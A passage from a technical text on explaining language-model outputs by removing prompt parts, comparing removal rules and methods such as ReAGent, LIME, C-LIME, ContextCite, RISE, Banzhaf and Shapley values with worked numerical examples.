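| Deletion | did go to | 5% | 2.89 |
| Placeholder | did [MASK] go to | 50% | 0.59 |
| Substitution of "indeed" | did indeed go to | 3% | 3.40 |
| Substitution of the likeliest word | did not go to | 90% | 0 |
| Averaging (95% "not", 5% "indeed") | both versions | 85.7% | 0.05 |

Deletion gives "not" a high score, but that score compares the sentence with its opposite, not with a neutral version. Filling the gap with the most likely word restores "not", since few other words fit between "did" and "go". For the same reason, "not" dominates the average. A score of 0.05 correctly measures how much the word adds once the rest of the sentence is known, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the answer depends on the word.

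In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found this effect in Kim and colleagues' averaging method, which always scored a highly predictable word near zero, however much the classifier relied on it. Across six metrics and three datasets, they found no evidence that averaging was better than deleting one word at a time. They also found that deleting a single word hardly reduced the classifiers' accuracy, so the damage that averaging was meant to avoid was small. For text generation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with BERT's suggestions and saw no measurable benefit. Both results weaken the case for substitution in methods that remove one word at a time. Methods that remove half the prompt at once do more damage, so the choice of rule may matter more for them.

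The removal rule can also change how well a set of scores appears to perform. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens, removed the rest, and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping random tokens. For attention-based scores on a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, it did so 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with substitution, where 50% is chance. For the same model on long film reviews, the figures were 71% with deletion and 92% with substitution. They recommend reporting results under both rules. This is good advice for a score that matters, because agreement makes the score more credible and disagreement is a reason to read the altered prompts.

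### ReAGent: repeated random substitution

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use substitution to explain one output token at a time. The replacement words come from RoBERTa, which learned to fill in masked words. The method starts with random scores for the context tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Choose 30% of the context tokens at random.
2. Replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
3. Compute Δp, the fall in the probability of the output token.
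4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens if Δp is positive, and lower the scores of all the others.

The update treats the scores as weights. It multiplies the weight of every replaced token by (1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp), divides every other weight by the same factor, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1, Δp is 0.6 and the factor is 1.6/0.4 = 4, so the weight of each replaced token grows 16 times relative to the others. A comma replaced together with the crucial name gains as much as the name does. The update can distinguish the two only in later rounds, when the random choice replaces one without the other.

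Before each round, the method replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the output token is still among the model's three most likely predictions, the method stops and returns the current scores. In the published algorithm, this check also runs before the first update. If the output token is easy to predict from almost any part of the context, the method could therefore stop immediately and return its random starting scores.

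ReAGent's final scores are positive shares of importance. A token that makes the output less likely ends up near zero, so the method could not show that sentence C works against "Röntgen". The shares also become more uneven over more rounds, so a token with twice the score of another doesn't have twice the effect. ReAGent needs no gradients, but it does need the output token's probability, and a 200-token answer takes 200 separate runs.

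### Probabilistic attribution: averaging over the vocabulary

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* carries averaging to its logical end. It tries every token in the vocabulary, and it takes the weights from the model under study instead of from BERT. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, and x₋ᵢ for the prompt with the token at position i unknown. The position still exists, but any token could be there. The score is

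Aᵢ = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | x₋ᵢ) ]

The numerator is the usual probability of the answer. The denominator is an average over every token w that could fill the gap:

P(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w P(y | x with w at position i) × P(w | x₋ᵢ)

The difficulty is the weight P(w | x₋ᵢ), the probability of w given the text on both sides. A generator only supplies the probability of a token given the text before it. Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, supplies the rest:

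P(w | x₋ᵢ) = P(w | before) × P(after | before, w) / Σ_u P(u | before) × P(after | before, u)

Here "before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the gap, and u ranges over the vocabulary. Each factor is now the probability of some text given what precedes it, which the model can compute.

In the Curie sentence, suppose the model gives "not" a probability of 19% after "did" and "indeed" 2%. Suppose also that the rest of the prompt is twice as likely after "not" as after "indeed", and that it rules out every other word. The weights are proportional to 0.19 × 2 = 0.38 and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, or 95% and 5%. The weighted average probability of "No" is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.857, and the score is log(0.90/0.857) = 0.05, as in the table.

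A negative score means the answer would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. In the paper's example, a small Llama model was asked when the Cassini probe was launched and gave a confused reply that began with "1997?". The second half of the heading "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured "entence" in its place. Changing the heading to "Sentence" or the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a coherent answer.

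Because the weights favour words that fit, very unnatural prompts receive little weight. Every candidate token at each position requires another pass through the model. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 40-token prompt needs about five million passes. The researchers used a supercomputer's GPUs to compute the full sums without approximation, for seven short prompts and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. They suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens as future work.

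Kim and colleagues had already used such a shortcut with BERT, dropping every candidate with a probability below 0.00001 and rescaling the remaining weights. Dropping candidates is riskier with a generator, because a token can look improbable from the text before it and still be the only one that fits the text after it. Even with such shortcuts, an exact average is infeasible for larger units. Two unknown tokens have more than 16 billion combinations in Llama's vocabulary, so the practical choices for whole sentences are deleting them or sampling a few substitutes.

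## LIME and RISE: scores from random masks

Given a target score, a set of units and a removal rule, every mask yields one number, v(S). LIME and RISE both compute this number for many random masks. LIME fits a linear formula to the results and uses its coefficients as scores, while RISE gives each unit the average target score over the masks that keep it. The two formulas often agree, and the choice of masks can matter far more than the choice of formula. For example, the same sentence can score 3 when each mask removes half the prompt and 0.1 when no mask removes more than two sentences.

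### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain classifiers. LIME imitates the model near one input with a surrogate, a much simpler model whose coefficients people can read. For text it has five steps:

1. Split the text into d units and write each mask as a list z, with a 1 for every unit kept and a 0 for every unit removed.
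2. Draw N random masks.
3. Query the model on the text that each mask leaves, and record the target score v(z).
4. Give each mask a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the altered text is to the original.
5. Fit the linear surrogate b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d to the recorded scores. The coefficient wᵢ is the score of unit i.

The fit minimises a weighted squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients:

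Σ π(z) × [v(z) − b − (w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d)]² + penalty(w)

where the sum runs over the N masks. Ribeiro and colleagues used the penalty as a hard limit, allowing at most K words to have a non-zero coefficient, because nobody can make sense of hundreds of them. Finding the best K words exactly takes too long, so they chose the words with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refitted the chosen words by ordinary least squares.

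An example from the LIME paper shows why LIME's scores are useful. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy didn't reveal.

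Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 masks, which took under three seconds for a random forest on a laptop. With a language model that takes one second per query, the same number would take 83 minutes. Later versions for text generation changed the sampling mainly for this reason.

### The Nobel example and the Banzhaf value

Three sentences have only eight masks, so one can query all of them instead of sampling. Suppose that all eight have the same weight and there is no penalty. Each combination of B and C then occurs once with A and once without it, and least squares gives A the difference between two averages:

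- with A: (−1 − 1 − 2 − 1) / 4 = −1.25
- without A: (−7 − 1 − 10 − 2) / 4 = −5
- score of A: −1.25 − (−5) = 3.75

B also scores 3.75, and C scores −3.75 − (−2.5) = −1.25. These are the Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value of a unit is its average effect over all subsets of the other units, with each subset counted equally:

Banzhafᵢ = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over the subsets that do not contain i. For A, the four effects are 6 with an empty prompt, 0 when B is present, 8 when C is present and 1 when both are, which average to 3.75. The leave-one-out score uses only the last of these. The Banzhaf value therefore credits A with what it does when B is missing, and it shows that C is harmful, which the leave-one-out score of 0 hid.

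The surrogate does not imitate the model very well. Its intercept b is −6.25, so for A and B together it predicts a log probability of −6.25 + 3.75 + 3.75 = 1.25, which would be a probability of 349%. It sums separate effects, so it cannot represent that the second correct sentence adds nothing to the first. Over the eight masks, the surrogate accounts for 72% of the variance in the target score. The three Banzhaf values add up to 6.25, although adding all three sentences raises the target score by 6. Shapley values weight the subsets differently and always add up to the exact difference.

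The coefficients change if only the full prompt and the three single removals get weight. The fit then has four values and four unknowns, so it is exact, and the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores of 1, 1 and 0.

### LIME's default settings for text

The standard LIME software lies somewhere between these two cases. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what it does. The units are distinct words, and removing a word removes every occurrence of it. For each mask the software first picks how many words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then picks which ones. About half the masks therefore remove more than half the words. The weight of a mask that removes s words is

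π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

The expression 1 − √(1 − s/d) is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask that keeps everything. The bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At the default ν of 0.25, a mask that removes a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one that removes half has a weight of 0.50, and one that removes nine tenths has a weight of 0.02.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can change the sign of a score. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The sign also changes with bandwidth for the Nobel values. The LIME rows below assume many samples and no penalty.

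| Masks and weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt and single removals only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All eight masks, equal weights | 3.75 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| LIME's sampling, no distance weights | 4.3 | 4.3 | −0.7 |
| LIME's sampling, default distance weights | 3.3 | 3.3 | +0.4 |

With its default settings, LIME would give C a small positive coefficient for "Wilhelm Röntgen", although adding C never raises the target score in the original table. The distance weights give the empty prompt almost no influence, and the sampling rarely includes the full prompt. The best linear fit to the other six masks is poor and misses the value for C alone by 4 points. A prompt with only three units is an extreme case, but it is worth running a second fit at another bandwidth before interpreting any small coefficient with an unexpected sign.

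The software's default penalty is ridge, which is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with λ = 1. It shrinks every coefficient towards zero but makes none exactly zero. With one query for each of the eight Nobel masks, it would cut the scores by a third, to 2.5, 2.5 and −0.83. With 5,000 equally weighted queries, it would change them by less than 0.1%, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis. Anyone who uses fewer queries to suit a language model should therefore reduce λ too.

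Random sampling adds further error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation that users tend to overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge as the number of masks grows, but the number their guarantee requires is impractical because it contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which is more than 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth ν. In their experiments, however, the coefficients stayed close to the theoretical values over 100 runs with 5,000 masks each, on reviews with about 30 distinct words.

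They also showed that LIME's scores are linear in the target as long as there is no limit on the number of units. Given the same masks, the scores for two output tokens therefore add up to the scores for their summed log probability, so one set of queries can explain both each token and the whole generated answer.

### C-LIME: removing a few units at a time

Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted LIME to text generation and called the method C-LIME. Their first change was to scale the number of queries with the number of units. A regression needs several observations per coefficient, and they found that 5 to 10 queries per unit gave good results. A 40-sentence article then takes 200 to 400 queries instead of 5,000.

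The second change is a limit K, set to 2 or 3, on how many units one mask can remove. This keeps every altered prompt close to the original. With K = 2, a 40-sentence article keeps at least 95% of its sentences. C-LIME also replaces LIME's distance weights by giving each number of removals from 0 to K the same total weight, split equally among the masks that remove that many units. There is no penalty, so every unit is scored and ranked.

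To save queries on larger models, C-LIME was applied only to the phrases or words inside the sentences with the highest leave-one-out scores. In the only direct comparison possible, with the same units and number of queries, C-LIME identified important text better than Captum's version of LIME.

The limit on removals makes C-LIME underrate sentences that repeat the same fact. Suppose that an article contains A, B and 38 irrelevant sentences, but not C. Removing both A and B lowers the target score from −1 to −7, but removing either alone does not change it. Even if C-LIME tested every pair, it would give A and B weights of only about 0.1 each, whereas masks that remove half the sentences at random would give them 3 each. In practice, 40 sentences have 780 pairs and five queries per sentence make only 200 queries, so most runs would never remove A and B together and would score both zero.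 If the same fact appeared four times, no run with K = 3 could find it.

C-LIME therefore refines leave-one-out more than it replaces it. It suits prompts in which each fact appears once, and it avoids running the model on heavily masked text.

### ContextCite: a sparse surrogate

Cohen-Wang and colleagues made nearly the opposite choices in ContextCite. In each mask, every sentence of the context has an independent 50% chance of being kept. They describe the method as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel, meaning that all masks get the same weight regardless of distance. The surrogate is therefore global, meant to approximate the model for any selection of sentences, even a very small one.

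The target, g(z), is the log odds of the original statement, which can be the whole response or any part of it. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, where a straight line fits badly, whereas log odds can take any value. On the Nobel masks, switching from log probability to log odds changes the Banzhaf values only a little, from 3.75 and −1.25 to 3.98 and −1.41. ContextCite then fits a lasso regression:

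minimise (1 / 2N) × Σ [g(z) − b − (w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d)]² + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

with λ = 0.01. Unlike ridge, this penalty can make coefficients exactly zero. On the eight Nobel masks it would move every score 0.04 closer to zero and remove any score smaller than that.

The lasso matters most when there are fewer masks than sentences. In the Antarctica example, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 masks. Ordinary least squares then has no unique solution, because infinitely many sets of 98 coefficients fit 32 values perfectly. The lasso favours solutions in which few sentences matter. To test whether this assumption is realistic, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted how many changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The count was often small, even in long contexts. When only k of d sentences matter, the number of masks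 needed grows in proportion to k × log d, so doubling d from 100 to 200 increases it by only about 15%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log probability of each statement fell. With 32 masks, ContextCite consistently matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out needed about five times as many queries on the Wikipedia articles, which had 166 sentences on average. Using up to 256 masks could improve ContextCite's results further. Weighting the masks equally also identified more influential sentences than using Kernel SHAP's weights for estimating Shapley values, especially when there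 were few masks.

In one example, Llama-3-70B was asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011, and it answered Steven Wilson. The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, and the sentence listing the bands he had worked with scored 5.17. The surrogate predicts log odds, so a score of 7.96 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the predicted odds of the statement by nearly 2,900.

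A user who wants to explain another sentence of the same response can reuse the 32 queries and only has to fit a new regression.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information. Suppose five sentences each state the winner's name, and the answer's log probability falls by 6 only when all five are missing. If each mask drops each sentence with probability 1/2, only one mask in 32 removes all five on average. With 32 masks, 36% of runs would include no such mask and would give every copy a score of zero. With unlimited masks, each copy would score 6/16, or about 0.4. Masking half the sentences at random handles two copies much better than C-LIME does, but both methods fail when there are many copies.

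Keeping the earlier part of the response fixed can also hide a source, as it did for "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm". If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age may appear to have no source in the context. Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of others. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John.

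In a test on reading-comprehension questions, ContextCite's scores predicted the effect of random deletions less accurately for individual words than for sentences, though it still matched or beat the other methods on words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, which makes the lasso's assumption less realistic, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

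For any prompt, they recommend leaving a few masks out of the fit and checking how well the surrogate predicts the model's output for them. This takes little extra work, and a poor prediction is a good reason not to trust the scores. However, the check would miss the case of the five copies if the masks left out also never removed all five copies at once.

### RISE: the average over masks that keep a unit

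Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation to show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. RISE fits no surrogate. The score of a unit is the average target score over the masks that keep it, which they estimate from N random masks:

RISEᵢ = E[v(S) | S contains i] ≈ (1 / (N × p)) × Σ v(S) × zᵢ

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, and zᵢ is 1 when the mask keeps unit i and 0 when it doesn't. The average is high if the model gives a high score whenever unit i is present, whatever else is missing.

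In the Nobel example with p = 0.5, the averages are −1.25 for A, −1.25 for B and −3.75 for C. The ranking is the same as with the Banzhaf values. All three scores are negative because log probabilities are negative, not because A makes the answer less likely. The signs are meaningful only after the scores are centred. The average over all eight masks is −3.125, and subtracting it leaves 1.875, 1.875 and −0.625, which are half the Banzhaf values. Subtracting the average over the masks that remove the unit, instead of the overall average, gives the full Banzhaf values.

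With half the units kept, centred RISE and an unweighted linear surrogate therefore estimate the same thing, but the surrogate needs fewer masks for the same precision. RISE's simple average for A includes random variation from B and C, which the surrogate's regression accounts for. For the Nobel values and 32 random masks, the standard error of A's score would be about 0.9 with averages and 0.6 with a regression. This is a reason to prefer the regression when the number of queries is limited.

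Most of the original RISE method concerns making masks for images. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible masks, and removing scattered pixels can change a classifier's output erratically. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore made each mask from a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell had a 50% chance of being kept. They enlarged the grid to 256 × 256 with smooth transitions, which left many pixels partly dimmed, and cut out a 224 × 224 area at a random position. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of the maps were still noisy. Their paper also introduced the deletion and insertion tests, which researchers now use to judge other attribution methods.

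RISE is still used for images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it as a control because RISE treats every network as a black box and so favours no architecture.

### RISE on text

Text needs no grid, since sentences or words are natural units. It also has no counterpart to a half-dimmed pixel, so every unit is either kept or removed. A removal rule from the previous section replaces the black pixels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that without the enlarging step, a unit's RISE score is exactly the mean prediction over the masks that keep it.

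The normalisation should change too. RISE divides by N × p, the expected number of masks that keep a unit, rather than the actual number. This is fairly harmless for image classifiers, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, but it matters more for a long answer with a log probability of about −200. With 1,000 masks that each keep half the units, the number that keep a given sentence typically differs from 500 by about 3%, which alone shifts the sentence's score by about 6 points. That is as large as the effect of A on an empty prompt. Dividing by the actual count, or first subtracting the overall average from every target score, removes most of this error.

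The open-source library DIANNA has a version of RISE for text classifiers. According to the documentation of its *rise_text*, it uses 1,000 masks by default and replaces the removed words with a mask token. If the user doesn't set the share of words to keep, the program tries several shares and picks the one at which the class scores vary most from mask to mask. This is sensible, since masks that all produce the same output carry no information, but it requires many more queries. In the log of the tutorial *Interpreting a movie review sentiment model with RISE*, the program does nine trial runs, each as large as the final run, so explaining a nine-token review takes about 10,000 queries.

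That review is "A delectable and intriguing thriller filled with surprises." DIANNA set the share of words to keep at 20%. For the class "positive", the scores run from 0.70 for "and" to 0.87 for "intriguing", and the tutorial concludes that every word contributes positively. But every word also has a positive score for the class "negative", from 0.02 to 0.32. A word can't support two opposite classes. The scores are positive for both because they are uncentred averages of probabilities, which can't be negative.

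The same output shows roughly how noisy the scores are. The two class probabilities add up to 1 for every mask, so each word's two scores should also add up to 1. They add up to 0.88 for "delectable" and 1.08 for "A". These errors of 0.12 and 0.08 are large compared with the 0.17 between the highest and lowest scores for "positive", so the order of most of the words is unreliable.

Another of the tutorial's reviews is "The movie started great but the ending is boring and unoriginal!" The scores for "positive" average 0.35. Subtracting that average gives 0.22 for "great", −0.25 for "boring" and −0.09 for "unoriginal", so the signs match the words' sentiment. The tutorial includes a note that its results still need improvement.

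No published work appears to test RISE's scores on generative language models. *Noiser* (2025) and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compare LIME with other methods on such models but leave out RISE. A paper may also use the name RISE for something other than the scores, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does for the deletion test from the 2018 paper.

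The closest thing to a test is a small demonstration by Petsiuk and colleagues with an image-captioning model. They held the start of a caption fixed, masked the image, and averaged the probability of the next word, which gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". They did not mask the text, and they showed results for only one image. ContextCite offers better, though indirect, evidence. It uses equal weights and 50% masks to estimate nearly the same values as centred RISE, so its results suggest that those values are useful for text. The results don't show that simple averages would estimate them well from 32 masks.

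### How much of the prompt to keep

The share of units that each mask keeps affects what the scores mean. For each sentence, the table gives the average target score with that sentence present minus the average with it absent, when each of the other sentences is kept with the stated probability.

| Share kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.59 | 5.59 | −2.61 |
| 30% | 4.71 | 4.71 | −1.89 |
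| 50% | 3.75 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| 70% | 2.71 | 2.71 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 1.59 | 1.59 | −0.21 |

When the masks keep 10% of the prompt, A is usually alone, and its score is close to 6, its effect when added to an empty prompt. At 90%, B is nearly always there to replace it, and A's score approaches the leave-one-out score of 1. DIANNA's rule, applied to these log probabilities, would keep 30%. The rule can give a different share for every text and class, and in the tutorial it gave 20%, 40% and 50%. When the shares differ, scores from different prompts are not comparable, even for the same model.

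A, B and C rank the same at every share, but in other cases the ranking can depend on the share. Suppose two sentences in a prompt state the same fact, and the model must combine two others to get a second fact. Losing either fact lowers the target score by 6. A repeated sentence matters only when its copy is missing, so when masks keep a share p of the sentences, its score is 6 × (1 − p). Each of the other two matters only when its partner is present, so its score is 6 × p. Masks that keep 10% therefore give each repeated sentence 5.4 and each of the other two 0.6, while masks that keep 90% give them 0.6 and 5.4.

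When masks keep each sentence with 50% probability, all four sentences score 3, so 50% is a reasonable default. It also gives the most precise scores for a given number of masks, other things being equal. At 90%, only a tenth of the masks remove any particular unit, so the same precision takes nearly three times as many queries. But half the prompt may be too little for tasks that combine many facts. If an answer requires four sentences together, a 50% mask that keeps one of them has only a one-in-eight chance of keeping the other three.

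When extra queries are practical, it is worth computing the scores with two different shares of units kept, such as 30% and 70%. If a unit's score falls at the higher share, the unit has a substitute elsewhere in the prompt, and if its score rises, it depends on other text to have its effect.

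## Shapley values and the SHAP framework

Sentence A scores 5.59 when random masks keep 10% of the prompt and 1.59 when they keep 90%. The Shapley value averages over all possible shares of the prompt kept, so there is no need to choose one. The means of the five scores in the last table, 3.67 for A and −1.33 for C, match their Shapley values to two decimals. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in game theory for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members, given what every smaller group could earn. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this rule, treating the parts of the input as the members and the target score as the earnings.

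### An average over orders

Start with the bare question and add the three sentences one at a time. Each sentence gets the change in the target score at the moment it joins. There are six possible orders:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | −1.33 |

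The averages are the Shapley values. Every row adds up to 6, the rise from −7 with no sentences to −1 with all three, so the averages do too. Whichever correct sentence comes first gets most of the credit, and A and B end up equal because each comes before the other in half the orders.

A unit's contribution depends only on which units came before it, not on how they were arranged. One can therefore sum over sets instead of orders:

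φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of units, |S| is the size of S, and S runs over the sets that do not contain unit i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S precede i. For A, the empty set and {B, C} each have a share of 1/3, while {B} and {C} each have 1/6. A's Shapley value is therefore 6/3 + 0/6 + 8/6 + 1/3 = 3.67. The Banzhaf value uses the same four contributions but weights each by 1/4.

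### The additive form and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, a constant plus one score for each unit present:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

LIME's surrogate has the same form. The constant φ₀ is the target score with no units, −7 in the Nobel example. They require three properties of the scores:

- Local accuracy: for the full prompt, g equals the target score. The scores must then add up to v(ABC) − v(none), which is 6.
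- Missingness: a unit absent from the original input scores zero. This hardly matters for text, where only the units in the prompt get scores at all.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before to every set of other units, the unit's score does not fall.

LIME's default settings violate consistency on the Nobel values. In the Nobel model, C contributes −3 when added to an empty prompt, −1 when added to A or B alone, and 0 when added to both. In a model whose output doesn't depend on the prompt, C always contributes 0 and scores 0. C never contributes more in the Nobel model than in this one, so its Nobel score should be zero or less, but LIME gave it 0.4.

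The paper's main theorem, that the Shapley values are the only scores with local accuracy, missingness and consistency, is slightly too strong as stated. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample in which one always adds the units in the same order. With the order A, B, C, the scores would be 6, 0 and 0, and they too would have all three properties. Excluding them requires symmetry, the rule that two units with equal contributions to every set get equal scores. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry as redundant, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives the theorem without it. Few people would reject symmetry for A and B, so adding it to the theorem is a small change.

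Some researchers do want to reject it when they know where the information came from. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposal by Christopher Frye and others to average only over orders in which causes precede their effects. If the writer of B had copied the fact from A, only the three orders with A before B would count. The scores would be 6.67 for A, 0.67 for B and −1.33 for C, which still add up to 6, and nearly all the credit would go to the original. But the result depends on how much the user knows about the sources, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

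They also question additivity, the requirement that the scores for the sum of two targets equal the sums of the separate scores. Shapley's original derivation relies on it, but they see little reason to impose it on models that are not themselves additive. For generated text, however, additivity allows one to add up the scores for separate output tokens.

### KernelSHAP

Computing Shapley values from the formula takes all 2^d masks. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates them with LIME's regression. It has no penalty, and it gives a mask that keeps k of the d units the weight

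π = (d − 1) / [ (d choose k) × k × (d − k) ]

where "d choose k" is the number of masks that keep k units. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, so the surrogate has to match the empty prompt and the full prompt exactly. In practice one fixes the constant at v(none), makes the scores add up to v(full) − v(none), and fits only the partial masks.

With three units, the weight is 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 when k is 1 and the same when k is 2. All six partial masks therefore count equally. A and B are interchangeable, so call their common score a, which leaves 6 − 2a for C. The sum of squared errors is

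2(a − 6)² + (9 − 2a)² + (2a − 6)² + 2(1 − a)²

The terms come from A and B each alone, C alone, A with B, and the two pairs that include C. The minimum is at a = 88/24 = 3.67, which is the Shapley value. The unweighted fit that produced the Banzhaf values differs only in that it treats the empty and full prompts like any other mask.

The surrogate matches the model exactly when no features or all features are present, but it can be inaccurate for other subsets. For A and B together it predicts −7 + 3.67 + 3.67 = 0.33, which would be a probability of 140%. For C alone it predicts −8.33, but the true value is −10.

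With more units, the weights become very uneven. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which scores the question and image tokens of vision-language models, notes that the weights favour very small and very large sets, where a single unit's effect is easiest to see. For 30 sentences, the masks that keep or remove exactly one sentence have 26% of the total weight. Masks that keep 13 to 17 sentences have 8%, whereas 64% of ContextCite's masks would fall in that range. This may be why ContextCite's equal weights did better with few queries, since removing a single sentence from the full prompt gives no information about the other 29.

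Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with direct sampling of the Shapley formula on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. Over 200 repetitions, KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of model evaluations, particularly with a lasso penalty added. LIME's scores could differ substantially from the Shapley values however many evaluations it used. These trees are much simpler than language models, but KernelSHAP benefits from fitting all the scores together, which is also why regression has an advantage over RISE's averages.

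### What each score measures

On the Nobel values, the choice between methods comes down to which contributions they count:

| Score | A | B | C | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | How far would the target score fall if only this sentence were missing? |
| Added alone | 6 | 6 | −3 | 9 | What would this sentence do with no other sentences? |
| Banzhaf | 3.75 | 3.75 | −1.25 | 6.25 | What does it do on average if each other sentence has an even chance of being there? |
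| Shapley | 3.67 | 3.67 | −1.33 | 6 | What is its share of the difference between the full prompt and the bare question? |

A user deciding whether to delete one sentence from the prompt needs the leave-one-out score. Shapley values suit a user who wants to divide the prompt's whole effect among its parts. Percentages are still awkward when some scores are negative, since A and B would each get 61% of the effect and C would get −22%.

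An advantage of the Banzhaf value is that a pair of units gets the same total credit whether the user counts it as one unit or two. If A and B are merged, the Banzhaf value of the merged unit is 7.5, the sum of their separate values of 3.75 each. The merged unit's Shapley value is also 7.5, but the separate Shapley values add up to only 7.33. *Explaining by Removing* calls this property of the Banzhaf value 2-efficiency. The paper favours Shapley values overall because they divide the full effect and still account for interactions, but it accepts that the better property may depend on the use.

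Lundberg and Lee also asked people to assign credit. In one test, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are 1 and 1, while the leave-one-out scores are −3 and −3, because removing either symptom raises the score. In another test, three men together earned $5 for the best of their quiz scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers, from 30 people in the first test and 52 in the second, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. However, asking people to split a total encourages answers that add up to it. The tests also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

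### What SHAP unifies

The 2017 paper shows that six existing methods share the additive form: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three ways of estimating Shapley values. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations on the input with its activations on a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. According to the paper, layer-wise relevance propagation is the same procedure with all the reference activations set to zero. The three Shapley estimators are Shapley sampling values, Quantitative Input Influence, and Shapley regression values, which are computed by retraining a linear model on every subset of its inputs.

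All six methods write their result as a constant plus one score per unit, but LIME and DeepLIFT, as originally published, produce different scores. The theorem implies that methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy, consistency or both. RISE, which appeared a year later, is not among the six.

*Explaining by Removing*, by Lundberg, Lee and Ian Covert, places SHAP in a wider framework. It describes 26 methods by three independent choices: how to remove parts of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results as scores. For images, RISE replaces pixels with zeros, measures the prediction, and scores each part by averaging the predictions over the masks that keep it. Occlusion makes the same first two choices but scores each part by removing it alone. SHAP averages over possible values of the missing parts, measures the prediction, and summarises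 the results with Shapley values.

The choices can be combined freely, so the researchers could build and compare more than 60 new methods. The scheme also shows that the name "SHAP", when applied to a language model, specifies only the summary. Two SHAP explanations of the same answer can use different targets and removal rules and disagree completely.

### Sampling the orders

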